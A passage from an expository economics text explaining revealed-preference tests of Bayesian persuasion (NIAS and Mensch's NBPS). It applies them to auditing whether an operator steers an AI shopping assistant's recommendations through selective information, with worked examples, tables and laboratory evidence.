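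Pooling choices across people can hide errors in the same way, and this caveat applies to the laboratory evidence. In Caplin and Martin's 2011 experiment, 36 people repeatedly chose among three lists of 20 numbers, without a calculator. They earned $8 for picking the list with the highest total and $4 otherwise. They found the best list in 54% of rounds, but their pooled choices satisfied NIAS in all three versions of the task, which is consistent with using limited information well. In the version where the first list was best about 46% of the time, NIAS came closest to failing when people chose the second list. That list was best in 44% of those rounds and the third in 29%, so switching to the third would have earned them less on average.

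One bad recommendation therefore proves nothing, since it may have been the best choice given what the assistant had seen.

If the assistant fails the test, no signal scheme can explain its recommendations under the prior and utility that the observer assumed. The assistant may have a different utility, misread evidence, or be obeying an instruction to recommend S. Randomness alone can also cause a failure. Caplin reports that choices from the standard logit model, in which better options are more likely but never certain, can violate NIAS. For example, an assistant that knows whether S fits each user, and picks each option with probability proportional to *e* raised to that option's utility, recommends S to about 19 of the 30 suitable users and 26 of the 70 others, and fails. Doubling the utilities makes its choices less noisy, so it recommends S to about 22 suitable users and 19 others.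 It then passes, although it still makes errors that it had the information to avoid.

### When only the overall frequencies are known

Records that link each choice to the state are rare outside the laboratory. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge who decides on bail. An analyst can count how often the judge grants bail, but usually not how often it goes to defendants who would reoffend. A regulator might learn that an assistant recommends S to 60% of users without learning which users S suited.

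Something can still be tested, because the assistant's beliefs must average to the prior. Doval and colleagues prove that with two states, some information can explain the frequencies if and only if the prior lies between two weighted averages. The lower one uses the lowest belief at which each option is optimal (0.5 for S and 0 for R), the upper one uses the highest (1 and 0.5), and the weights are the frequencies of the options. If f is the share of users to whom the assistant recommends S, the condition is

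0.5 × f + 0 × (1 - f) ≤ 0.3 ≤ 1 × f + 0.5 × (1 - f).

The right-hand inequality holds for every f. The left-hand one gives f ≤ 0.6, so an assistant that uses its information well can recommend S at most 60% of the time, which is also the limit for an operator with full commitment.

In *Revealed Bayesian expected utility with limited data* (Rehbeck, 2023), choices fail the test if some rule for changing them, possibly a random one, would raise expected utility under every information structure consistent with the data. Suppose an assistant recommends S to 75 users. S fits at most 30 of them, so these recommendations are worth at most 30 × 0.5 - 45 × 0.5 = -7.5. Replacing each one with R would gain at least 7.5, whatever the assistant had seen. If the assistant recommended S to only 59 users, the same replacement could lower expected utility, because all 30 suitable users could be among the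 59.

The overeager assistant recommended S 59 times. It passes the test that uses only recommendation frequencies, but fails when the observer also knows which users S suited. The frequency test can detect an assistant that recommends S far too often, but not one that recommends S at a plausible rate to the wrong people.

It is also only as reliable as the numbers put into it. With a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the ceiling rises from 60% to 75%. An observer who doesn't know the prior can use the condition to put bounds on it. With the threshold back at 0.5, a rate of 75% for S is consistent with any prior from 0.375 to 0.875. Rehbeck shows that in special cases one can find such bounds by solving persuasion problems. The lower bound here illustrates the connection, because 0.375 is the prior at which an operator that only wanted to sell S could achieve a rate of at most 75%.

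Larger problems need more inequalities. Suppose exactly one of three products suits each user, and the assistant gains 1 for naming it and 0 otherwise. If it recommends the three equally often, Doval and colleagues' conditions imply that each product suits at least one user in nine, and that the shares of users suited by any two products differ by at most 50 percentage points. Doval and colleagues give a complete list of conditions for up to three states, and a four-state example where that list is not enough. The observer also cannot compute revealed posteriors from overall frequencies, and the other half of Mensch's test (NBPS) requires them.

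### No trace of who chose the information

Even with complete data, NIAS does not distinguish between sources of information. A rational assistant passes whether the operator shows it nothing, runs the compatibility check, reveals the truth about every user or uses the scheme that sells the most S. Caplin makes the general point that the condition does not specify how the chooser got the information.

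People pass it when nobody is filtering anything. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, reanalysed an experiment by the economists Dean and Neligh, in which participants saw 100 red and blue balls and had to judge whether 49 or 51 were red. The two answers were equally likely, and a correct one earned between 5 and 95 percentage points' chance of a cash prize. At the lowest reward, the joint frequencies were:

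| | 49 red | 51 red |
|---|---|---|
| Participant answers 49 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Participant answers 51 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

The choices satisfy NIAS, which requires only that the correct answer be the more common state in each row. The revealed posteriors are about 0.65 for an answer of 49 and 0.70 for an answer of 51, well short of certainty, although every ball was on the screen. Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest, and the choices passed NIAS at every reward level. Caplin and colleagues add that a machine-learning system trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays did not violate NIAS either. The participants' beliefs were as incomplete as those of an assistant behind a selective filter, but only the participants themselves limited what they learned.

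## Does the pattern fit an optimal persuader?

NIAS concerns the assistant, while the second condition in Mensch's test concerns the sender, whoever chose the information. It tests whether that sender could have done better. The observer tries to rearrange the assistant's beliefs so that every option still goes to the same mix of users, which leaves the sender's payoff unchanged whatever the sender wants. If the rearrangement leaves the assistant with only its prior belief about some users, as though it had been told nothing about them, then a sender who gains from persuasion could have done better by persuading the assistant in those cases too. The recorded scheme was therefore not the best one for any such sender.

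Mensch first posted this result in April 2025 and revised the paper in May 2026. In his Theorem 1, a record is consistent with a sender who strictly gains from persuasion if and only if it satisfies NIAS and this second condition, which he calls *No Balanced Prior/Outer-Point Signals*, or NBPS. Every record that passes is optimal for some possible sender, so no valid test using the same data and assumptions could reject more records.

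### Excluding the indifferent sender

Mensch's requirement that the sender strictly gain from supplying information rules out an operator that is indifferent to every outcome. Any scheme would be optimal for such an operator, so assuming one could explain every record that satisfies NIAS.

Let V be the sender's average payoff from its scheme, and v₀ its payoff when the receiver acts on the prior. The assumption is that V > v₀ whenever the record is *informative*, meaning at least one revealed posterior differs from the prior. An uninformative record, such as one in which the assistant recommends R to everyone, is easy to explain, because an operator that likes R best would tell the assistant nothing.

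This assumption excludes a company that runs a retrieval step because it came with the software, without any view on whether the step is worth running. Such a company's record can fail the test even if the company has never hidden anything from the assistant.

### A reshuffle within one menu

Mensch's first example has two states, a prior of 0.5 and revealed posteriors of 0.4 and 0.8. The posteriors must average to the prior, so the receiver's belief is 0.4 in 75 cases out of 100 and 0.8 in the other 25. The option she chooses at 0.4 would also have been her best choice at the prior. Suppose for simplicity that it is also her best choice at every belief below 0.4.

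The sender could then have split the 75 cases at 0.4 into 60 at 0.5 and 15 at 0. The receiver would still have chosen the same option in all 75, and the state would still have held in 30 of them (75 × 0.4 = 60 × 0.5 = 30). The sender's payoff depends only on how often the receiver chooses each option in each state, so it would not have changed.

In 60 of these cases, however, the receiver now has the same belief she started with, so the sender gets at most v₀ in each. If it ran its original scheme on those 60 cases, it would get V on average instead, a total gain of at least 60 × (V - v₀), so the original scheme was not optimal. This holds for any sender utility function, because the argument doesn't assume a particular one.

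### The condition in full

NBPS extends this reasoning to several menus at once. The observer takes some cases from the record and redistributes them with different beliefs. Let n(i, a) be the number of cases taken from menu i in which the assistant recommended option a, and let p(i, a) be the revealed posterior for that option on that menu. Let m(i, a, p) be the number of redistributed cases on menu i in which the assistant recommends a at belief p.

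The new beliefs have to come from a short list. For each option, the list contains the corners of the region where that option is optimal. It also contains the prior if the option is optimal there. The record satisfies NBPS if no non-negative numbers n and m meet all of these requirements:

1. For every option a: the sum over menus of n(i, a) × p(i, a) = the sum over menus and beliefs of m(i, a, p) × p.
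2. For every menu i: the sum over options of n(i, a) × p(i, a) = the sum over options and beliefs of m(i, a, p) × p.
3. The total of m(i, a, p₀) is greater than 0, where p₀ is the prior and the total covers menus on which the recorded choices were informative.

Each p is a list of probabilities, so the equations apply to every state separately. The equation for options holds fixed the total number of times, across all menus, that the assistant recommends each option in each state. An option may lose suitable users on one menu if it gains as many on another. The equation for menus holds fixed the average belief on each menu, so that some honest signal scheme could produce the new beliefs. The inequality requires the reshuffle to leave the assistant at its prior at least some of the time.

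Mensch writes n(i, a) as a weight β for the menu times the share π of that option among the cases taken from it. The two versions are equivalent, but counts are easier to check by hand.

### Why the condition is exact

Suppose a reshuffle of this kind exists. The observer can scale it down until no menu gives up more cases than it has. The sender's total payoff across all menus stays the same, because each option occurs as often as before in each state. But on at least one menu, the assistant's belief now equals its prior in some cases, and the sender could raise its payoff there by running its original scheme on those cases. The improved schemes would then give the sender a higher total payoff than the recorded ones, so on at least one menu the sender had a better scheme available. An optimal persuader's record must therefore satisfy NBPS.

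Mensch states this step using concavification. On each menu, the payoffs at the posteriors an optimal sender uses lie on a straight line, or on a flat surface if there are more than two states. No payoff at any other belief lies above it, and the payoff at the prior lies strictly below it. If a reshuffle puts weight on the prior without lowering the total, some other payoff must lie above the line for its menu, which contradicts optimality.

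The converse needs a sender's utility function, and *Farkas' lemma* supplies one. This is a standard result about systems of linear equations and inequalities: either a system has a solution, or a second system built from the same coefficients has one, but never both. Here the original system describes the reshuffle. If it has no solution, the second system does, and its unknowns are a number u(a, ω) for each option and state and a number λ(i, ω) for each menu and state. Mensch reads the u's as the sender's utilities and the λ's as the height of the line for each menu. The inequalities then require that:

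- at each revealed posterior, the sender's expected utility from the recommended option equals the height of the line;
- at each corner of an option's region, the expected utility from that option is no higher than the line;
- at the prior, the expected utility from any option that is optimal there is at least 1 below the line, if the record for that menu is informative.

The 1 only sets the scale, since multiplying all the utilities by a positive number doesn't change which schemes are optimal. Checking the corners is enough because every sender has an optimal scheme that uses only corner beliefs. A scheme that no corner can beat is therefore optimal.

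For example, the operator's best scheme for selling S leads to S at a belief of 0.5 and to R at a belief of 0. Let the operator's utility be 2 for S and 0 for R in both states, and let the line be 4p, where p is the probability that S fits. The payoff from S equals the line at 0.5, where both are 2, and lies below it at 1, where the line is 4. The payoff from R equals the line at 0 and lies below it at 0.5. At the prior of 0.3, the line is 1.2 and R gives 0, so the gap exceeds 1. All the inequalities hold, so the record is consistent with an optimal persuader.

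The same search finds no utility function that fits the original compatibility check, which led to R at a belief of about 0.14, whatever values the function gives to S. The payoff from R would have to be no higher than the line at 0, touch it at 0.14, and be clearly below it at 0.3. The gap between R's payoff and the line changes at a constant rate as p rises, so if the payoff starts at or below the line and meets it at 0.14, it cannot be below the line at 0.3.

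The theorem doesn't need Kamenica and Gentzkow's assumption that the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour. If the receiver never chooses some option, perhaps because she breaks ties against it, the observer can explain this by assuming that the sender places a low value on that option.

### One menu in the shopping example

According to Mensch's Proposition 3, a record from a single menu that satisfies NIAS fails NBPS exactly when two conditions hold. The record must be informative, and the receiver must sometimes choose an option that is optimal at the prior while holding a belief that could move slightly further from the prior without making another option better.

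The proposition is easy to apply to a shopping assistant, though Mensch does not discuss one. R is the only optimal option at the prior of 0.3, and it is optimal for beliefs from 0 to 0.5. In an informative record that passes NIAS, the revealed posterior after R is below 0.3 and can move further down unless it is already 0. The test therefore rejects such a record if and only if the assistant recommends R to at least one user whom S fits.

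| What the assistant learned | S recommended to users it fits | S recommended to other users | Revealed posterior after R | NIAS | NBPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 0.3 | Passes | Passes |
| Result of the operator's best scheme | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 | 0 | Passes | Passes |
| Result of a milder slant | 30 of 30 | 20 of 70 | 0 | Passes | Passes |
| Whether S fits, with certainty | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 0 | Passes | Passes |
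| The same, with one suitable user missed | 29 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 0.014 | Passes | Fails |
| Result of the compatibility check | 21 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 0.14 | Passes | Fails |

Missing even one suitable user rules out every possible motive, because any operator that gains from persuasion here wants the assistant to recommend S to all 30. This is obvious if the operator prefers to sell them S. If it would rather they bought R, it can gain from persuasion only by selling S to unsuitable users. Each suitable user who is recommended S lets it include one unsuitable user without pushing the assistant's belief below 0.5. If the operator gains from making this trade once, it also gains from making it with all 30 suitable users.

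This argument assumes that the operator can find out which users S fits. In the theory, the sender can choose any signal scheme, including one that reveals the state perfectly. A real retrieval system has only reviews, specifications and whatever the user typed. For example, the operator whose search finds nothing for 10% of users fails the test even if it persuades as well as it can, because the assistant still recommends R to 3 users whom S would have suited. An observer could avoid this problem by defining the state as the most that the operator's data can reveal about a user, but would then have to know what those data are.

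The compatibility check is another example of how an operator could be steering the assistant even when the pattern fails the test. The check raised recommendations of S from 0 to 35 in 100 users, and an operator might well have chosen it for that purpose. It fails the test because it is a poor way to persuade, whatever the operator was trying to achieve.

Real data also contain errors, so an observer can't insist on a posterior of exactly 0. Mensch says that any application must allow for some noise in decisions, and that laboratory studies have done so by adding random error terms to the choice probabilities. Suppose the observer tolerates R for up to 5% of suitable users, and we draw the assistant's two rates of recommending S at random, as before. The test is then demanding by Bronars's standard, because about 2% of records would pass both conditions, compared with 21% for NIAS alone.

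But the added strictness applies only to R. If the assistant recommends S to every suitable user, it can also recommend S to anywhere from 0 to 30 unsuitable users and the record will pass. So the test passes both an operator that tells the assistant the truth about every user and one that sells as much of S as it can. On a menu with more options, the assistant may never recommend the option that is best at the prior, and then Proposition 3 rejects no record that passes NIAS.

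The milder slant in the table shows that a record can pass the test even if the motive that fits it explains little of the operator's behavior. An operator that wanted to sell S would sell it to more than 20 unsuitable users, and one that minded selling it to them would sell it to fewer. The record passes because it is optimal for an operator whose only concern is that suitable users should not be sent to R. This operator loses 1 whenever that happens and is indifferent to everything else, including what happens to the other 70 users. It still strictly gains from persuasion, so Mensch's exclusion does not apply to it.

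An observer who finds this operator implausible can strengthen the test. Mensch shows how to add the assumption that other beliefs besides the prior are strictly worse for the sender if the record does not contain them. Suppose the observer assumes this about the belief 0.5. Under the milder slant, the assistant recommends S to 50 users at a belief of 0.6, and these can be split into 40 at 0.5 and 10 at 1, so the stronger test rejects the record. It still accepts the operator's best scheme and the perfect check, whose beliefs are at corners and cannot be split. The observer has to defend the extra assumption about the operator on other grounds.

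### Three shortlists

Several menus together can expose a sender whose record passes on each one separately. Mensch gives an example with three options and three menus, which we adapt here to tents. A user camps either in summer or in winter, with equal probability. A summer tent is worth 2 to a summer camper and -1 to a winter camper, and a winter tent is worth the reverse. An all-season tent is worth 1 to both. Let p be the probability that the user camps in winter. When all three tents are on the shortlist, the assistant should recommend the summer tent if p is at most 1/3, the winter tent if p is at least 2/3, and the all-season tent in between.

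With all three tents on the list, the assistant recommends the summer tent at a belief of 1/3 and the winter tent at 2/3. With only the summer and all-season tents, it recommends the summer tent at 0 and the all-season tent at 1. With only the all-season and winter tents, it recommends the all-season tent at 0 and the winter tent at 1. The operator has apparently given the assistant partial information with the long list and full information with the short ones.

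Each list satisfies NIAS and, on its own, is consistent with Proposition 3. The all-season tent is the best choice at the prior on all three lists. The assistant never recommends it on the long list, and on the short lists recommends it only at a belief of 0 or 1, which cannot move any further from the prior. But the three lists fail when tested together. The table shows a reshuffle for six users per list, with the belief p in each case.

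| Tents on the shortlist | Recorded recommendations | After the reshuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Summer, all-season, winter | 3 summer at 1/3; 3 winter at 2/3 | 3 summer at 0; 3 winter at 1 |
| Summer, all-season | 3 summer at 0; 3 all-season at 1 | 3 summer at 1/3; 2 all-season at 1/2; 1 all-season at 1 |
| All-season, winter | 3 all-season at 0; 3 winter at 1 | 1 all-season at 0; 2 all-season at 1/2; 3 winter at 2/3 |

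Before the reshuffle, winter campers make up 1 of the 6 users recommended a summer tent, 5 of the 6 recommended a winter tent and 3 of the 6 recommended an all-season tent. All three numbers are the same afterwards. Each list also has 3 winter campers among its 6 users before and after, so Bayes' rule holds. But 4 users are now at the prior of 1/2. Mensch gives the three menus weights of 6, 5 and 5, the numbers of cases that the reshuffle takes from each list. One all-season recommendation stays where it was on each of the short lists.

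The contradiction can also be explained simply in terms of the operator's motives. On the list without a winter tent, the operator revealed the season. If it had revealed nothing, the assistant would have recommended the all-season tent to everyone, so the operator must prefer the summer tent for summer campers. It could also have blurred the information so that some winter campers got the summer tent, but it did not, so it likes the all-season tent at least as much for them. By the same reasoning, the list without a summer tent shows that the operator prefers the winter tent for winter campers and does not prefer it to the all-season tent for summer campers. An operator with these preferences wants each group to get the tent for its season. On the long list it could have achieved this for everyone by revealing the season, but it sent a third of each group to the wrong tent.

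For a strong test, an observer should therefore collect recommendations from varied shortlists that share some products. If no product appears on two lists, the equation for options has to hold on each list separately, and the combined test is no stronger than a set of single-menu tests.

Pooling the lists also requires assuming that the operator's utility for a given product and type of user is the same on every list. If the maker of the winter tent paid a commission only while the long list was in use, the operator could have been an optimal persuader throughout and still have failed the test. An observer would have to choose a period in which commissions were stable, or vary the shortlists too quickly for the operator to change its terms.

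A simpler hypothesis than persuasion is that the operator's pipeline shows the assistant the same information whatever the shortlist. Doval and colleagues identify conditions under which a single information structure can explain choices across several decision problems. No single structure explains the tent data, because a pipeline that revealed the season on the short lists would have revealed it on the long one too.

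### Different groups of users and numerical scores

The share of users a product fits often differs between groups, such as first-time and returning customers. Mensch's Theorem 4 extends the test to data in which the prior varies between menus or within one menu. The two conditions stay the same, except that each dataset has its own prior.

This can help in the shopping example even if the menu is always {S, R}. Suppose there are two groups of 100 users, and S fits 30% of one and 70% of the other. In the 30% group, the record matches the operator's best scheme for selling S. In the 70% group, the assistant recommends S to everyone it fits and R to everyone else. Each record passes the test on its own. But in the 70% group, an assistant that learned nothing would have recommended S to all 100 users, so an operator that moved the 30 unsuitable ones to R must prefer R for unsuitable users. In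 the 30% group, the operator got the assistant to recommend S to 30 unsuitable users when revealing the truth would have sent them to R, so no single aim explains both records.

A change in the prior can also remove the sender's reason to persuade. In one of Mensch's examples, the receiver chooses between options a, b and c, which are optimal for her in the lower, middle and upper thirds of the range of beliefs. The sender gets 1 from a or c and 0 from b. At a prior of 0.5 the receiver would choose b, so the sender strictly gains by revealing the state. At a prior of 0.2 she already chooses a, so revealing the state is still optimal for the sender but no better than revealing nothing. If the sender revealed the state at this prior, the observer could not attribute this to a wish to persuade.

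Mensch also adapts the test to problems in which both parties care only about an average, such as a laptop's expected battery life. The receiver's belief then reduces to one number, and the observer has to check only the ends of each option's interval and the possible true values within it. The reshuffle must meet an additional restriction, because an honest report can blur differences in battery life but cannot spread the expected values more widely than the true ones. Theorem 3 gives a version of NBPS that includes this restriction.

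### What the computer has to do

Once the observer has listed the corner beliefs, testing for a reshuffle is a *linear program*, the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Efficient methods for this have existed for decades. In its utility version, the single-menu shopping example has 7 inequalities and 6 unknowns, 4 for the operator's utilities and 2 for the line. An example with two states and 20 shortlists of 5 products each, drawn from 30 products, would have 100 unknowns and typically no more than about 320 inequalities. An ordinary laptop can solve that at once.

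If the record passes, the program also returns a sender utility that explains it, although usually many others would too. If the record fails, the program returns a specific reshuffle, like the one in the tent example, which a third party can check by adding up the rows.

Listing the corners is hard when there are many states. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts about a user matter, which makes 1,024 states, and S is the better product in half of them. Even with only S and R on the menu, the boundary between their regions has a corner for every pair of states in which one favours S and the other favours R. That makes 512 × 512 = 262,144 corners, in addition to the 1,024 at which the assistant is certain of the state. Each further option on the menu can divide the regions again.

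Computer scientists call this task *vertex enumeration*. Mensch notes that nobody knows whether it can be solved in polynomial time in general, though it can be when the number of states is fixed. *An Explicit Formula for Vertex Enumeration in the CUT(n) Polytope* (2025) describes the task as still prohibitively complex for general polyhedra and reports that it is NP-hard in unbounded cases. The regions of beliefs are bounded, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the NP-hardness result does not apply to them.

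The test's running time depends largely on the length of the list of vertices. *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* (2026) explains that, in well-behaved cases, a method called reverse search takes time proportional to the number of vertices, multiplied by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of dimensions and inequalities. An observer can therefore run the test whenever the list is short enough to write down. This favours audits built around a few clearly defined states, such as whether a charger fits a phone, over attempts to model everything that might matter to a shopper.

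### Tests that need other data

Other economists have characterised persuasion by its observable consequences, but applying their results would require data that is harder to get. *An Axiomatic Model of Persuasion* (Jakobsen, 2021) starts from the sender's ranking of all information structures for each menu, together with the receiver's choices after each signal. For an AI assistant, an observer would need to know which retrieval and ranking rules the operator prefers to which others, and would then already know most of what the test is meant to show about whether the operator is steering.

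The later paper *Revealed Persuasion* (Jakobsen 2024) uses only the receiver's choices, but assumes that the observer sees them for every finite menu of *acts*, where an act specifies a lottery over outcomes for each state. There are infinitely many such menus. If state-dependent choices come from persuasion, they determine both the receiver's and the sender's utilities, up to the choice of scale and zero point. They also determine the prior, unless the two parties have the same preferences. Mensch's observer, by contrast, has to know the receiver's utility in advance.

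A menu of two opposite bets can reveal the sender's preferences. Suppose the receiver prefers outcome x to outcome y. One option gives her x if a certain event occurs and y if it does not, and the other does the reverse. If the sender also wants her to get x, it tells her whether the event has occurred, and she always picks the winning bet. If the sender wants her to get y, it tells her nothing, and she has to choose based on her prior. Her choices therefore show whether the sender agrees with her about x and y, and enough such menus reveal the sender's whole ranking. An auditor who could write the assistant's shortlists might use the same method, but it works only if the sender is an optimal persuader.

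The paper's main purpose is not to test that assumption. Jakobsen gives six axioms that characterise persuasion in terms of the receiver's ranking of menus, and adapts them to state-dependent choices. He assumes the prior is known in both cases. He leaves finding the axioms for data that show only how often the receiver chooses each option overall as an open problem. Mensch's conditions apply to any finite set of menus the observer has.

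Operators influence assistants by choosing the shortlist as well as the information. Higashi, Ozbek and Takeoka (2025), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion*, study a principal who first chooses an agent's menu of options and then what the agent learns. A smaller menu can protect the principal from the agent's bias, while a larger one lets the agent make better use of information. The observer can infer the principal's cost of information from how the principal ranks menus. Higashi and colleagues describe their approach as complementary to those of Jakobsen and Mensch. The observer would need to know which shortlists the operator prefers, including ones it never used, to apply this approach to an assistant.

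## What a pass or a failure says about the operator's aims

A perfect check passes both of Mensch's conditions, because an operator with the assistant's utility would have chosen it. It also passes them with any number of menus, as long as the information had some value to the users on each one. A sceptic can therefore say that the general test doesn't distinguish a harmful operator from an honest one.

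### A commission that leaves no trace

Suppose the operator cares about its users exactly as the assistant does, but also earns a commission b whenever the assistant recommends S. If we measure b in the same units as the users' utility, the operator's own utility is:

| | S fits | S does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant recommends S | 0.5 + b | b - 0.5 |
| Assistant recommends R | 0 | 0 |

The operator wants all 30 suitable users to get S. It must also decide how many unsuitable users to add. Call that number x. It can't exceed 30, because the assistant's belief would then fall below its threshold. The operator's total payoff is

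30 × (0.5 + b) + x × (b - 0.5).

If b is below 0.5, every unsuitable user lowers this total, so the operator sets x to 0 and reveals everything. If b is above 0.5, every unsuitable user raises it, so the operator sets x to 30 and the assistant recommends S at a posterior of exactly 0.5. When b equals 0.5, the commission just offsets the harm to an unsuitable user, so the operator is indifferent between all values of x from 0 to 30.

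| Commission b | Unsuitable users who get S | Posterior after S | Operator's payoff | Value to the users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 27 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 0.5 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 60 | 0 |

All four records pass the general test, and an operator with a commission of 0.4 leaves exactly the same record as one with no commission. A regulator would probably still want to know about the commission, even though the users lose nothing at 0.4. Raising it to 0.6 eliminates everything the users gain, and nothing in the record at 0.4 indicates this.

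The figure of 0.5 also assumes that the operator counts users' losses in full. If the operator counts them at half their value, a commission of 0.25 is enough to make it pool suitable and unsuitable users.

### If the operator cares only about sales

We can answer the sceptic by assuming more about the operator. Mensch's Theorem 2 covers senders with transparent motives and shows that a record is consistent with such a sender if and only if it satisfies NIAS and a stricter version of NBPS.

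The ordinary NBPS condition considers only reshuffles in which every option still goes to the same mix of users. An operator with transparent motives doesn't care about the mix, so a reshuffle leaves its payoff unchanged as long as each option occurs as often as before. In the notation of the previous section, the requirement for each option a becomes

sum over menus of n(i, a) = sum over menus and beliefs of m(i, a, p).

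The other two requirements stay the same. This allows more reshuffles, so more records fail.

Mensch illustrates the difference with three equally likely states and three options. Option 1 is always worth 0 to the receiver. Options 2 and 3 are each worth 2 in the state with the same number and -3 in the other two states. The receiver should therefore choose option 2 or 3 only if the matching state has a probability of at least 0.6. (Mensch writes 0.4 for option 3, but his utilities imply 0.6, and the example works either way.) In the data, she always picks the option whose number matches the state.

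A sender who shares her preferences would have arranged exactly this. For a sender with transparent motives, however, the following reshuffle of 90 cases is just as good, because each option still occurs 30 times:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver chooses option 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Receiver chooses option 2 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Receiver chooses option 3 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

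Each choice is still optimal for her, since the favourable state has probability 2/3 whenever she picks option 2 or 3. But in the 30 cases where she picks option 1, her belief equals her prior, so the original scheme was not optimal for any sender with transparent motives who gains from persuasion.

The same argument rejects full information in the shopping example. The assistant recommends S to 30 users and R to 70, and the operator could have obtained the same totals like this:

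| | S fits | S does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends R at the prior of 0.3 | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Recommends R at a posterior of 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Recommends S at a posterior of 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The assistant has now learned nothing about 50 users. If the operator revealed the truth about them, it would gain 15 more recommendations of S. With its best scheme it would gain 30, bringing the total to 60, as before.

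Only one informative record passes. The assistant recommends R to everyone at the prior, so an operator that preferred to sell R would tell it nothing. The only other transparent motive is to sell as much S as possible, and the operator achieves this only if the assistant recommends S at a belief of exactly 0.5 and R only at a belief of 0.

| What the assistant learned | General test | Test for transparent motives |
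|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes | Passes |
| Result of the operator's best scheme | Passes | Passes |
| Result of a milder slant | Passes | Fails |
| Whether S fits, with certainty | Passes | Fails |
| Result of the compatibility check | Fails | Fails |

Suppose the observer again tolerates R for up to 5% of suitable users, and also allows the rate of S for unsuitable users to fall up to 5 percentage points below 3/7. About 0.2% of randomly drawn records would then pass this stricter test, compared with about 2% for the general test. An informative record that passes the stricter test would therefore be a very unlikely coincidence if nobody was selling S.

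A pass doesn't prove that the operator is indifferent to its users, because the operator with a commission of 0.6 counts their losses in full and leaves the same record as an indifferent one. A failure doesn't clear the operator either, because the one with a commission of 0.4 fails. The assumption of transparent motives needs support from outside the data, such as a contract that pays the operator for each recommendation with no deduction for returns. Many sellers don't satisfy the assumption, because returns and complaints make an unsuitable sale less profitable.

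### Working back to the operator's utility

An observer who would rather not assume a motive can ask which motives fit the record. Mensch's Proposition 4 describes the set of sender utilities consistent with the data:

- If two utility functions both explain the record, so does any average of them.
- Multiplying a utility function that fits by a positive number gives another that fits. So does adding an amount that depends on the state but not on the option.
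- If the receiver never chooses an option, lowering the sender's utility for it never spoils the fit.
- If an option is never optimal for the receiver at any belief on any menu, the data contain no information about how much the sender likes it.

Because of the second property, only two numbers matter in the shopping example. Let g be the operator's gain when a suitable user gets S instead of R, and let h be its gain when an unsuitable user does. The records then imply the following about g and h, and about the commission b if the operator otherwise shares its users' interests.

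| What the assistant learned | Operator's gains | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | g ≤ 0 and g + h ≤ 0 | -0.5 or less |
| Whether S fits, with certainty | g > 0 and h ≤ 0 | Above -0.5, up to 0.5 |
| Result of a milder slant | g > 0 and h = 0 | Exactly 0.5 |
| Result of the operator's best scheme | h ≥ 0 and g + h > 0 | 0.5 or more |

A negative commission means that the seller of R pays it. These ranges are wide, but a regulator could still use the last row. An operator that shares its users' interests has a negative h, because it loses whenever an unsuitable user gets S. No such operator would have chosen the scheme that sells the most S, so the record rules out this benign motive even though the record passes the general test.

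The observer can test for a specific motive by adding it to the linear program as a constraint on the operator's utilities. Under transparent motives, each option has the same utility in every state. Under shared interests, the operator's utilities are a positive multiple of the assistant's. A commission adds the same amount to the operator's utility from every sponsored product. These constraints are all linear, so the program remains easy to solve. Mensch expects applied work to need such adaptations when the hypothesis concerns a particular form of sender preferences.

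However, the test for shared interests is less useful than it looks. When full information is available at no cost, a benevolent operator would never let the assistant recommend the wrong product, so on this menu the test only checks for mistakes. Every real assistant makes mistakes, if only because the operator can't find out everything about a user.

The commission is easier to estimate when the operator sponsors several products. Suppose each competes with a safe rival, fits 30% of users, and is worth k to those it fits and -k to the rest. The assistant's threshold is still 0.5, and the operator starts to pool users when the commission b exceeds k. If the assistant makes no mistakes about a product with k = 0.5 but, out of every 100 users, recommends one with k = 0.2 to 30 whom it doesn't fit, the commission must lie between 0.2 and 0.5. The commission of 0.4 that was undetectable for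 S would therefore be detectable for products where users lose less from a bad choice. This assumes that the operator earns the same commission on every product and gives users' losses the same weight for each.

### Steering that fails the test

As the compatibility check showed, an operator can steer the assistant and still fail the test. This can happen even when the operator uses its best scheme. Suppose it tries the scheme on half of its 100 users for a month and shows the assistant nothing about the other half. The assistant recommends S to 15 suitable and 15 unsuitable users in the first half, and R to everyone in the second. The record for each half passes both the general test and the test for transparent motives. But an observer who doesn't know about the trial will combine the two records and find that the assistant recommended R to 15 users whom S fits, and the combined record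 fails every version of the test.

This is an ordinary way to run a website, so failures of this kind could be common. A failure shows that the operator did not use one optimal scheme for everybody in the data. Whether it is also evidence against steering depends on how close real persuaders get to the optimum.

### How well people persuade in the laboratory

In an experiment, the experimenter pays the senders and so knows what they want. Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, gave each sender two red cards and three blue ones to put into red or blue envelopes. A computer picked one envelope at random. The receiver saw how the sender had filled the envelopes and the colour of the one picked, then guessed the colour of the card inside. Receivers earned money for guessing correctly, and senders earned money when the receiver guessed "red".

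In theory, the sender should put both red cards and two blue ones into red envelopes. A receiver who sees a red envelope is then exactly indifferent between guessing red and blue, and if she guesses red, the sender wins 80% of the time. With only one blue card in a red envelope, her belief that the card is red rises to 2/3 and the sender wins 60% of the time. Using one blue card is better unless indifferent receivers guess red at least three times in four. Nguyen treated using one blue card as the best strategy.

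In pilot sessions with six strategies and 16 paid rounds, the senders chose more or less at random. Nguyen then cut the menu to four strategies, ran 80 paid rounds with 84 participants, and showed them the average payoff of each strategy so far. By the end, about 70% of senders were choosing the best one. The receivers behaved as the theory predicts in 91% of rounds.

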